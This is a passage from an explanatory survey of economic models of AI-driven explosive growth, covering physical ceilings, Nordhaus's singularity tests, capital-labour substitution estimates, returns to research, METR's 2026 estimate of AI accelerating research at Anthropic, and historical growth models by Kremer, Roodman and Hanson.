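In one scenario, a superintelligence improves itself until its ability at cognitive tasks becomes infinite at a finite date. If it can also raise productivity at physical tasks without limit, output becomes infinite too. But if physical productivity has a maximum, the explosion in intelligence raises productivity by only a finite amount.

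That finite gain could still change growth a great deal. Suppose that cognitive and physical tasks each make up half of production, that machines do all of them, and that σ between tasks is ½. Suppose also that cognitive tasks become infinitely productive while physical ones don't improve at all. The economy can then move all its capital to physical tasks, which doubles their output. Total output doubles again because cognitive work is no longer scarce, so each unit of capital produces four times as much. In the AK economy that saves 25 percent of its output, growth rises from 5 to 35 percent a year and stays there.

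A maximum on productivity therefore limits the growth rate, while a fixed supply of an essential resource limits output. The economy in this example could keep growing by 35 percent a year until it ran short of energy or could no longer get rid of all its waste heat.

### What an infinite value means

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a literal infinity. He compares them with physics models, in which an infinite value often marks the point where some neglected effect must take over. Until then the model can fit well, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until they run short of food.

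An infinite value can also be harmless if it comes from the choice of measure. Suppose a machine fails on one task in 100, then one in 1,000, and then never. The average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, but reliability rises only from 99 to 100 percent. Ord warns that some popular measures of AI progress could behave this way. An infinite score would then mean that the machine had mastered a possibly narrow set of test tasks.

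Physical limits constrain national output because producing more of it takes matter, energy and time. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, calculate that growth of just 2 percent a year for 100,000 years would multiply output by 10^860. To show how implausible this is, they imagine that people turn the entire mass of the Milky Way into human beings, each producing 10^100 dollars' worth of value a year. Growth over those 100,000 years would still average only about 0.3 percent a year.

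They also argue that the speed of light rules out exponential growth in the very long run. A civilisation expanding in all directions at that speed fills a volume proportional to t³, where t is the time since it began expanding. Its supply of matter therefore grows at the rate 3/t, which is 20 percent a year after 15 years, 2 percent after 150 and 0.3 percent after 1,000.

Sandberg and Manheim accept that people can value the same matter more when it is arranged better, but they argue that a finite amount of matter has only a finite number of arrangements. This rules out infinite value, but not 2 percent growth for 100,000 years. Such growth would multiply the economy by about 10^860, and the number of possible arrangements is vastly larger than that. Their case against growth on that scale depends instead on how much value one person could plausibly produce. Neither argument limits growth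 much over the next century, since an economy could grow a millionfold and still be far below these limits.

For practical purposes, the height of the first ceiling matters more than the existence of a final one. Ord suggests modelling a ceiling with a term that is negligible at first and eventually cancels growth. Applied to the explosive equation with ε = 1, this could look like

dx/dt = c·x²·(1 − x/M)

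where x starts at 1 and M is the ceiling. If c is 0.02, growth starts at about 2 percent a year, and without the ceiling x would become infinite in year 50.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of the starting level | Fastest growth | Year in which x reaches half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% a year | 51 |
| 100 | 50% a year | 51 |
| 1,000 | 500% a year | 50 |

The height of the ceiling hardly affects when the surge in growth occurs, but it does affect how fast output grows. With a ceiling of 10, an economy would grow for a few decades no faster than several countries already have, whereas with a ceiling of 1,000, its output would increase enormously within a few years.

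Trammell and Korinek think a hard resource constraint is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future, which implies a high ceiling. Aghion and colleagues give more weight to essential processes that are hard to improve, and think there may be little future growth if nobody can improve them.

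## Tests of the conditions in economic data

An economy heading for explosive growth should look different from a steadily growing one long before it nears any physical limit. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out which statistics should change first and looked for those changes in American data. Most had not happened, and the trends that did point towards an explosion would not produce one until about 2100 or later. The working paper's data end between 2012 and 2014, and a journal published the paper in 2021. Later economy-wide figures are mostly consistent with his findings, although progress inside at least one AI company has sped up sharply.

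### Seven tests for a singularity

In Nordhaus's model, labour is fixed and technical progress improves only information capital, such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour is above 1, information capital takes a growing share of income. As that share approaches 100 percent, the economy behaves like an AK model with improving machines, so growth accelerates without limit but output stays finite at every date. Nordhaus dates the singularity to the year in which growth passes 20 percent. In his simulation, that happens when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent, assuming that capital improves by 10 percent a year and the elasticity is 1.25.

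The model predicts six changes in production, and Nordhaus added a test of consumer spending. Growth can rise if consumers spend a growing share of their money on the goods that improve fastest, which is Baumol's cost disease in reverse. He compared prices and spending for up to 90 categories of goods since 1929. On average, when a good's relative price fell by 10 percent, spending on it fell by about 2 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 0.8. The estimate for the period after 1990 is higher, at about 1.2, but it is too imprecise to rule out a value below 1.

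| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the American data showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods that get cheaper | It shifted slightly away from them, 1929–2012 | Negative |
| Productivity growth rises | 1.3% a year, 1949–2014, and slightly slower after 1990 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by about 0.47 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | 1.4% a year in 1960–90, 1.5% in 1990–2000, 0.5% in 2000–12 | Negative |
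| Capital grows much faster than output | Capital per unit of output fell in all three periods | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012, information equipment from 1.8% to 3.7% | Positive |
| Wages grow faster | 1.8% a year in 1960–90, 2.0% in 1990–2000, 1.1% in 2000–13 | Negative |

For the two positive tests, Nordhaus extended the trends to estimate when each measure would reach 80 percent. Capital's share of income would do so around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century. Information equipment and intellectual property together rose from 4.6 to 10.1 percent of private capital in 52 years, and at that growth rate they would take about 140 more years to reach 80 percent.

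The income trend has continued at almost exactly the projected pace. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, the share of business income not going to workers rose from 36.1 percent in early 2000 to 47.2 percent in mid-2026, or 0.42 percentage points a year. At that rate it would reach 80 percent in about 2104. In September 2025, Trammell and Korinek reported that an unfinished update of Nordhaus's analysis left his conclusions unchanged. The supply chains for robots and computers also showed little sign of explosive growth driven by machines that build machines.

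### What the tests could miss

Several of these signs are specific to Nordhaus's model, and explosive growth can occur without them. In one of the simulations by Aghion and colleagues, growth accelerates for 150 years while the capital share stays constant, so the income test would not detect the acceleration. The wage test is ambiguous because slow wage growth could mean that machines are either poor substitutes for workers or very good ones. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), additional AI capital lowers wages once AI and labour are close enough substitutes, which requires an elasticity of substitution above 3 if ordinary capital has an exponent of one third.

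A rising capital share can also have causes unrelated to AI, and Nordhaus mentions housing and measurement error. In his data, capital's share rose while capital per unit of output fell, which is another reason for doubt. If capital were a gross substitute for labour and accumulation were driving the change, both should have risen. If the two were gross complements, capital's share would rise as capital became scarcer, but capital per unit of output fell by only 0.2 percent a year after 2000, far too little to explain the rise in the share. Automation is one possible explanation for the rest.

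Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, raised a different objection, that official statistics miss much of what digital technology produces. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy most information technology, and any gain they make from it shows up in their measured output. Consumers' purchases of it are about 2.5 percent of GDP. If statisticians understated productivity growth in these goods by 10 percentage points a year, measured total productivity growth would be too low by 0.25 points. (The 2015 paper gives 0.025, which looks like a slip.) Including free internet services would add about 0.04 points to the correction. Corrections of this size would raise growth from 1.3 to about 1.6 percent, which is still far from an explosion.

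### How easily machines have replaced workers

Economists estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, from how much firms change their capital per worker when wages change relative to the cost of capital. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of capital and firms then use 3 percent more capital per worker, σ is 0.3.

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collects 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average is 0.9, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1 that most economic models use for convenience. But the less precise studies found higher values on average, although precision should make no difference to the average. This suggests that researchers tended to publish large, statistically significant estimates and leave out the others. Correcting for that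 bias lowers the average to 0.5.

Gechert and colleagues then gave more weight to studies that compare industries instead of countries and that use information on firms' demand for both capital and labour. Their preferred estimate is 0.3, and its 95 percent confidence interval extends up to 0.6. They accept that "best practice" is partly a matter of taste. Still, other recent estimates are below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 paper by Alwyn Young that finds 0.4 to 0.5, and *GATE* takes a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from a 2019 survey. At any of these values, investment alone can't sustain growth.

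Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman argue that capital's share of income has risen because wealth has grown faster than income, which is possible only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above 1. Trammell and Korinek call this claim controversial and add that a σ above 1 should also have made growth accelerate. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as capital. A rise in house prices increases wealth relative to income without adding any houses, but σ depends on the quantity of capital. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2012) finds that faster capital accumulation can't account for the fall in labour's share of income in American manufacturing.

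### Past machines and future machines

Most of the capital in these estimates is buildings, vehicles and equipment that need people to run them. The result can change when economists separate out newer kinds of capital. In *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, Jerbashian used panel data from European countries and found that information technology and intellectual property together are gross substitutes for labour, while traditional capital is a gross complement. This does not fit easily with the falling share of income that goes to computers in the United States. Intellectual property may explain the difference, since it has become a larger part of American capital while computers have not.

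There is very little evidence on AI itself. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) notes that the usual estimates of the elasticity of substitution concern traditional capital and that none exists for AI in Latin America. It therefore tries values from 0.8 to 1.6, based on indirect evidence about which occupations AI can affect. Capital can never drive growth alone at the low end of that range, but it might at the high end.

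The elasticity also depends on whether it is measured for a single factory or for the whole economy. Oberfield and Raval cite Hendrik Houthakker's 1955 result that the whole economy can have an elasticity of 1 even if every factory uses machines and workers in a fixed ratio. When capital becomes cheaper, no factory changes its methods, but the factories that use a lot of capital expand and the others shrink.

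Tasks work in a similar way. In the simplest version of the task model, where machines and people are equally productive at every automated task, firms choose

K/L = f/(1 − f) · (wage/cost of capital)^σ

Here σ is the elasticity between tasks, which measures only how firms shift between tasks when the method of doing each task stays the same. But when wages rise, firms also automate more tasks, which raises f. The table shows what an economist would measure after wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of capital, if σ is 0.3 and machines initially do half of the tasks.

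| Automated share after wages rise | Increase in capital per worker | Measured elasticity between capital and labour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.3 |
| 51% | 7% | 0.7 |
| 60% | 54% | 4.6 |

The elasticity between tasks is 0.3 in every row. A measured elasticity of 0.7 between capital and labour is therefore compatible with weak links that severely limit output, which is why Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. The last row shows why even a century of low estimates is a poor guide to the effects of machines that can do any task. With such machines, a small change in wages could make many more tasks worth automating, and the measured elasticity would then jump from well below 1 to well above it.

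Young's results also fit the task model in another way. He found that technical change has made capital less effective over time, which is hard to believe because machines have plainly improved. In the task model, automation itself makes capital less effective.

### Measuring the returns to research

The other condition for an explosion concerns research. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues estimated the returns to research, r = λ/β, in a 2020 paper called *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* If technology grows steadily, more research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

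λ × (growth of research effort) = β × (growth of technology)

r = (growth of technology)/(growth of research effort)

If research effort grows by 4 percent a year and technology improves by 1.3 percent, r is about 0.32, close to the estimate of one third for the American economy.

The estimate of r is much higher for computer chips than for the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek explain that chip efficiency doubled about every 18 months, a continuous rate of 46 percent a year, while the research workforce grew a fifth as fast. That makes r about 5. Chip companies needed 2 percent more research to improve technology by 10 percent, whereas the economy as a whole needed about 30 percent more.

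But this calculation attributes all the progress in chips to chip researchers, including any that came from better software, chemicals or optics developed elsewhere. If outsiders produced half of that progress, r would be 2.5. The estimate also depends on how progress is measured. The amount of AI computing power a dollar buys now grows about 1.3-fold each year, a continuous rate of 26 percent. If the chip workforce still grew by 9 percent a year, r would be about 2.8 by this measure. In the network model of Davidson and colleagues, that value would raise the automation threshold from 13 to 19 percent.

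For software, the estimated return is close to the critical value of 1. Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, which reports that the computing power needed for many AI capabilities halves each year, while the number of researchers takes somewhat longer than a year to double. That implies a return slightly above 1, well within the range of estimates in the studies that Tadepalli compares.

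These figures depend on what counts as research effort. If software efficiency doubles each year while the number of researchers grows 1.8-fold, r is 1.2. But AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. If that computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, and mattered as much as staff, r would fall to 0.78. Software could then no longer sustain an explosion on its own, although r would still exceed the 0.67 that the six-year scenario of Davidson and colleagues requires.

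### The American economy in 2026

The latest figures for the economy as a whole show little sign of take-off.

| Indicator | What an explosion driven by capital should bring | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour in business | Growth far above 2% a year | Up 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 |
| Labour share | A steep fall | 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9% in early 2000 |
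| Computers' share of business income | A sustained rise | 3.0%, down from 4.3% in the dot-com boom |
| Spending on information processing equipment | A sustained rise | About 1.7% of GDP in 2024 |

Only the labour share has clearly moved in the predicted direction, and its fall doesn't require gross substitution. If σ between tasks is ½ and capital per worker has grown by half since 2000, then in the task model a rise in the automated share of tasks from 72 to 80 percent would reduce labour's share from 63.9 to 52.8 percent. Jones and Tonetti's ChatGPT-based measure of the automated share rose from 72 percent in 2000 to 81 percent in 2023. The close match is partly luck, since the calculation ignores improvements in machines, but it shows that gradual automation could produce a fall of this size even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

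The investment figure predates much of the AI building boom. If the stock of Nvidia chips has kept doubling every ten months, it has grown about sevenfold since mid-2024, so spending has probably risen. But investment is weaker evidence than income because it reflects what companies expect to earn.

### Faster research at an AI company

Evidence from inside the AI industry is very different. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure whether AI speeds up its own development. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding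 year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times, a figure Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders can't check METR's judgment about AI's role, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

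Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity. If better algorithms and more training compute each contributed half of past progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, that tripling takes a ninefold increase in effective labour. Cotra puts the necessary increase at 4 to 9 times at the start, and at perhaps 10 times after months of faster progress have used up easy ideas.

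Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up from internal models. With equal weights for labour and experiments, this would make algorithmic progress about 3.5 times as fast and total progress about 2.2 times as fast. If labour has a weight of one third, these figures fall to about 2.3 and 1.6. METR's estimate of 1.9 lies between the two figures for total progress, so the staff's figure is plausible even though people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

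This is strong evidence that machines already contribute a great deal to one kind of research. It doesn't show whether the feedback can sustain itself, because the company needs further increases in research effort just to keep up the new pace. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, so people remain weak links there.

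The step from AI research to national output is even more uncertain. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR considers the link to broader abilities unclear. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI may also need data from people's everyday work to learn what it can't learn from the internet. If so, progress would come to depend on the size of the economy, no matter how many artificial researchers a laboratory could run.

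### Would an explosion give any warning?

Whether economic data would reveal an explosion in advance depends on where the explosion starts. Suppose AI services receive 0.5 percent of national income and their quantity doubles every year relative to everything else, a growth rate of 69 percent a year in continuous terms. Their contribution to growth is their share of income times this growth rate. If the elasticity of substitution between AI and other inputs is 2, the share rises as AI becomes abundant.

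| Year | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of national income | 0.5% | 2.0% | 7.4% | 14% |
| Percentage points added to growth | 0.3 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 9.6 |

After four years, the income share has quadrupled but growth has risen by only about one percentage point, which a statistician could easily mistake for a few good years. The income share is therefore the better early signal. If the elasticity were ½, the share would halve every year and AI's contribution to growth would soon disappear.

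An explosion that begins in AI research could come with much less warning. By the formula T = 1/(ε·g₀), an economy with ε = 0.5 that was already growing by 4 percent a year would still be 50 years from the explosion. But if AI software were improving at 100 percent a year with ε = 0.25, it would be only four years away, and for most of that time AI software might be too small a part of the economy to affect national growth. Trammell and Korinek conclude that steady economic data can't rule out a sudden change, because the theory predicts little warning.

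For the same reason, calm data can't be evidence for such an explosion. But some fast scenarios would be visible in the data. At the network model's 13 percent threshold, AI would already earn far more than all computers do now. Even the six-year scenario assumes that AI does 5 percent of human tasks outside software research. With an elasticity of 1 between tasks, AI would then receive about 3 percent of national income, roughly as much as all computing receives today.

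Earlier signs should appear in research budgets. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that capital's share of spending on AI research is rising at an accelerating rate. That share almost directly measures ξ, the research exponent on capital, in the field where automation is fastest. Companies know these figures long before government statisticians do, but they publish few of them.

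## Whether past growth accelerated in the same way

For most of history, better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas, some of which improved farming again. Labour could therefore accumulate much as capital does. Investment can't produce labour today, but automated research would restore the loop with machines in place of people. World population and output grew faster and faster for thousands of years, which looks like evidence that such a loop can work. But the acceleration stopped in the twentieth century, and the strength of this evidence depends on why it stopped.

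### A forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* that predicted an infinite human population on Friday, 13 November 2026. As Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, explains, they fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates of world population. The result was a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinitely steep at a fixed date:

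population = 179 billion/(2026.87 − year)^0.99

Because the exponent is almost exactly 1, population doubles each time the number of years left halves. Its growth rate is nearly proportional to its size, so ε in the explosive equation is about 1.

The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that November 13 was von Foerster's birthday and that the estimate had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) had already reported that von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls from conversations with him that he wanted people to control population growth before the planet's limits did.

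The formula's predictions stayed close to the actual population for three decades. The table compares the two, using population figures up to 1990 from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 1 January 2026 | About 200 | Over 8 |
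| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | Over 8 |

In 1990 the population was still larger than the formula predicted, but it had grown by only 1.8 percent a year during the 1980s, while the formula called for 2.4 percent. It stayed above the curve until about 1993 only because of its lead from earlier decades. Growth rates are therefore a better test of this kind of forecast than levels, which can look right for years after the underlying process has changed.

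Shendruk notes that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, and that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster's equation did not allow for this decline, because it described how fast population had grown at each size without accounting for what made people have more or fewer children.

### Why more people meant more ideas

Kremer supplied the missing economics. Suppose that people (L) work a fixed amount of land, which receives a share γ of income:

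Y = A·L^(1−γ)

Output per person is then A/L^γ. If people have more surviving children whenever income is above subsistence, population rises until income falls back to that level. Population therefore grows 1/γ times as fast as technology. If the land share γ is one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises population by 3 percent and leaves income per person unchanged.

Kremer also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Since everyone can use an invention, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast:

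growth of A = c·L

growth of L = (c/γ)·L

This is the explosive equation with ε = 1. It gives von Foerster's curve, here derived from assumptions about food and ideas. Kremer tested it on population estimates going back a million years. Over that period, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth a year until the next estimate | Growth at 0.52 points per billion |
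|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The line fits surprisingly well for one with a single parameter, although wars and plagues interrupted the trend. The Mongol invasions and the Black Death kept population flat or falling between 1200 and 1400.

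Kremer's fuller model also includes an end to the acceleration. Raising children takes time, so population can't jump straight to the level that new technology can support. If technology improved by 2 percent a year and land received a third of income, population would have to grow by 6 percent a year to hold income at subsistence. People don't reproduce that fast, so income rises. Based on evidence from modern families, Kremer assumed that parents above a certain income have fewer children as they get richer. Faster technical progress thus leads to higher incomes and eventually to slower population growth. Without this slowdown, he notes, his equations would give an infinite population in finite time.

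How hard ideas are to find matters here too. If discovery depends on λ and β as in the models of automated research, the exponent becomes

ε = λ − γβ

Growth accelerates if λ exceeds γβ. This is the same condition as for a fully automated economy with limited land, except that λ now measures the contribution of people. With λ = 1 and today's β of about 3.1, ε would be roughly zero if land's share were one third, which Kremer calls generous for a poor farming economy, and 0.7 if it were one tenth. His estimates of ε from the population data are higher, between 0.9 and 1.4, so either ideas must have been easier to find in the past than β = 3.1 implies, or extra people must have helped more than proportionally.

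Kremer reconciled the long record with modern growth by setting λ at 1.2 and β at 0.6, which puts returns to research at 2, compared with the estimate of one third for the American economy. Most of the gap arises because the two calculations measure research effort differently. Kremer counted the whole population, and assumed that it grew by 1 percent and technology by 2 percent. The lower estimate counts only effort devoted to research, which has grown much faster than population. The whole population is probably the better measure for a world of farmers who improved their tools as they worked, but it is a poor guide to what another million specialists would discover today.

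### Regions that lost contact

World population is a single series, and many things besides the number of inventors changed over a million years. Kremer therefore compared separate populations. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several regions and nearly ended contact among them. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been more advanced when Europeans reconnected them after 1492.

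| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

The levels of technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australia had hunters and gatherers, and Tasmania lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and fire-making. Tasmanians had also lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, there would be only a 1 in 24 chance of the four surviving regions falling into this order.

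That is suggestive, but four regions are very few, and size brings other advantages. A large landmass probably has more wild plants and animals worth domesticating, for example. The model also matches the regions' ranking better than their actual densities. To reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, population growth has to respond to population size more than six times as strongly as it does in Kremer's world data. Even then, the model gives the Americas only 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the estimate he used. The comparison supports a link between population and invention more than it supports this particular equation.

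### A forecast for world output

An explosion in output doesn't require an explosion in population, so the more relevant test uses output. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a random version of the same process to estimates of gross world product, the output of all countries together. In outline,

growth of output = c·Y^ε − δ + random shock

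The shocks represent events such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries. With them, the equation produces many possible histories instead of one curve, which gives a range of dates for an explosion and a chance that it never happens.

Roodman's preferred estimate of ε is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In simulations starting from world output in 2019, output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of the runs, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. The median date varies with the data used.

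| Series | Estimated ε | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Output since 1,000,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Output since 1,000,000 BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Population since 10,000 BC | About 0.5 | 2175 |

The near-certainty holds only if the equation is right, and recent decades are evidence against the equation. Nineteenth-century growth was faster than the fitted model predicts. Since 1960, each new output figure has landed lower in the range that the model predicts from the previous figure.

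Without shocks, an explosion in 2047, 28 years after 2019, requires initial growth of about 6.5 percent a year at ε = 0.55, since T = 1/(ε·g₀). World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing only 3.7 percent a year. Starting from that rate, the same ε gives an explosion around 2069, more than 20 years after the 2047 date.

Roodman does not take the infinity literally either. He sees it as a sign that the world economy is less stable, both upward and downward, than standard growth theory suggests. In one simulation, he let production use up natural resources. Output began to explode, the resources collapsed, and output fell to zero.

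### How much of the record is guesswork

The world's population in 10,000 BC can only be estimated. One database that Roodman draws on gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 100 percent for that date, 75 percent for AD 1 and 25 percent for 1700. For earlier periods, researchers disagree even about the order of magnitude. A widely used figure of half a million people before 500,000 BC seems to come from an arithmetic error, since multiplying the source's land area by its population density gives nearly 10 million.

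Kremer answers that early growth was tiny on any estimate. A population that takes thousands of years to double is growing at close to zero percent a year, and doubling or halving the starting figure barely changes that. Roodman scaled all the early output figures up or down in proportion to their uncertainty, and his median date stayed between 2043 and 2050.

This answer defends the claim that growth has accelerated, but it gives less support to the claim that output and population are independent evidence of it. Historians have estimated incomes for only a few early dates. Roodman filled the gaps between them by assuming that income per person rose with population, and he assumed a constant subsistence income before 10,000 BC. The ancient part of his output series is therefore largely derived from the population series.

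### One curve or several jumps

Accelerating growth can be described as a sequence of steady growth modes as well as by a smooth hyperbola. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world output as three such modes, each of which eventually overtook the one before.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2,000,000 BC |
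| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

Hanson's average error is 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But his jump model has an advantage in this comparison because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. Few of the early figures are reliable, so a flexible model can fit bends in the data that may be errors. When Roodman graphs the same history with time on a logarithmic scale, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small ripples around a straight line.

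Like Roodman's model, Hanson's fits recent growth poorly. Its doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 11 percent a year once industry fully takes over, but the latest doubling of world output took 19 years.

If past growth followed a smooth curve, it should keep accelerating without any special event, whereas if it came in jumps, it should stay steady until a new mode appears. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that the second view raises the question of whether a still faster mode is possible. Hanson noted that industry grew more than a hundred times as fast as farming, and farming more than a hundred times as fast as hunting. Another jump of that size would bring a doubling time of about two weeks, or days in Hanson's later version. Two earlier jumps are very weak evidence for the size of a third, and even weaker evidence for its date.

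### When income stopped producing people

The most serious objection is that American output per person has grown at a steady rate for more than a century, which implies that ε has been close to zero at the economic frontier over that period.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, replies that the fall in birth rates explains both why growth accelerated for so long and why it later became steady. Labour, capital and technology could accumulate together as long as extra output led to a larger population. Once richer parents chose smaller families, extra output still led to more machines but no longer to more inventors. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, makes the same argument and adds that AI could restore the feedback from output to innovation by turning money into researchers.

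The loop may soon reverse. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated in August 2026 that world fertility has probably fallen below the level that replaces each generation, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They expect population to peak at about 9 billion in 2056, whereas the United Nations had forecast a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

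The reply convincingly explains world population and total output, but it fits the frontier less well. By Kremer's figures, growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 percent a year during the nineteenth century and then roughly levelled off, while world population growth kept rising until the 1960s. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s without a matching fall in income growth. Something else must have kept income growth steady. Rising research effort may have offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but the two would have had to stay closely matched for over a century. Roodman concedes that no theory explains the steady growth as simply as the loop explains the acceleration.

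History therefore supports the view that growth can accelerate when higher output increases the inputs to discovery. It can't show that machines will become such an input, or that ε would return to its old value if they did. If ε returned to 0.55 while world output was growing by 3 percent a year, the explosion would be about 60 years away. The feedback from output to discovery could also be faster with machines than it ever was with people, because the stock of AI chips is growing far faster than the human population ever did. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, at a rate that doubles the population in about 35 years.

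## How economists judge the models

Most economists in this debate accept similar equations, but their estimates of what AI will add to yearly growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point to about 30 points, partly because they are answering different questions. The low estimates are for AI's effect on existing work within ten years, and the high ones are for an economy in which machines can replace people altogether. The rest of the gap comes from a few assumptions, mainly about how long the last human tasks would limit output.

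### The case for 30 percent growth

In June 2021 Davidson defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the present pace. At 30 percent a year, output doubles every 2.6 years. He called explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) report in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that he tentatively put the probability at 30 percent, given sufficiently advanced AI.

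His case depends on AI that substitutes very well for people in both production and research. Without such AI, he expects growth to slow, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers. He also gives some weight to our ignorance, since the growth rate has risen greatly over the past 10,000 years and 120 years of steady growth seems to him too short a record to rule out another rise.

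One objection he considered was that no part of the economy was growing explosively. AI's own inputs now are, with the stock of Nvidia chips doubling every ten months, or growing about 130 percent a year. But computing power grew very quickly for decades without changing the growth rate of the whole economy, so the growth in chips answers only part of the objection.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the same 30 percent growth threshold but measure growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a disaster would not count. Their first argument is that output and automated research feed back into each other. Output explodes if labour's share of production falls below 0.32, the same threshold as before.

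Their second argument needs no new ideas at all. Suppose that a digital worker costs c dollars of hardware and can do any job, and that the economy divides its investment between digital workers and ordinary capital. If labour has an exponent of 0.7, growth before wear is proportional to s/c^0.7, where s is the saving rate. Using American figures for capital and the workforce, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

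c < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. They estimated that hardware able to match the human brain's computing also cost roughly that much. The next table applies their formula to other costs.

| Hardware cost of a digital worker | $1,500 | $15,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth a year before wear, saving 20% | 150% | 30% | 13% | 6% |

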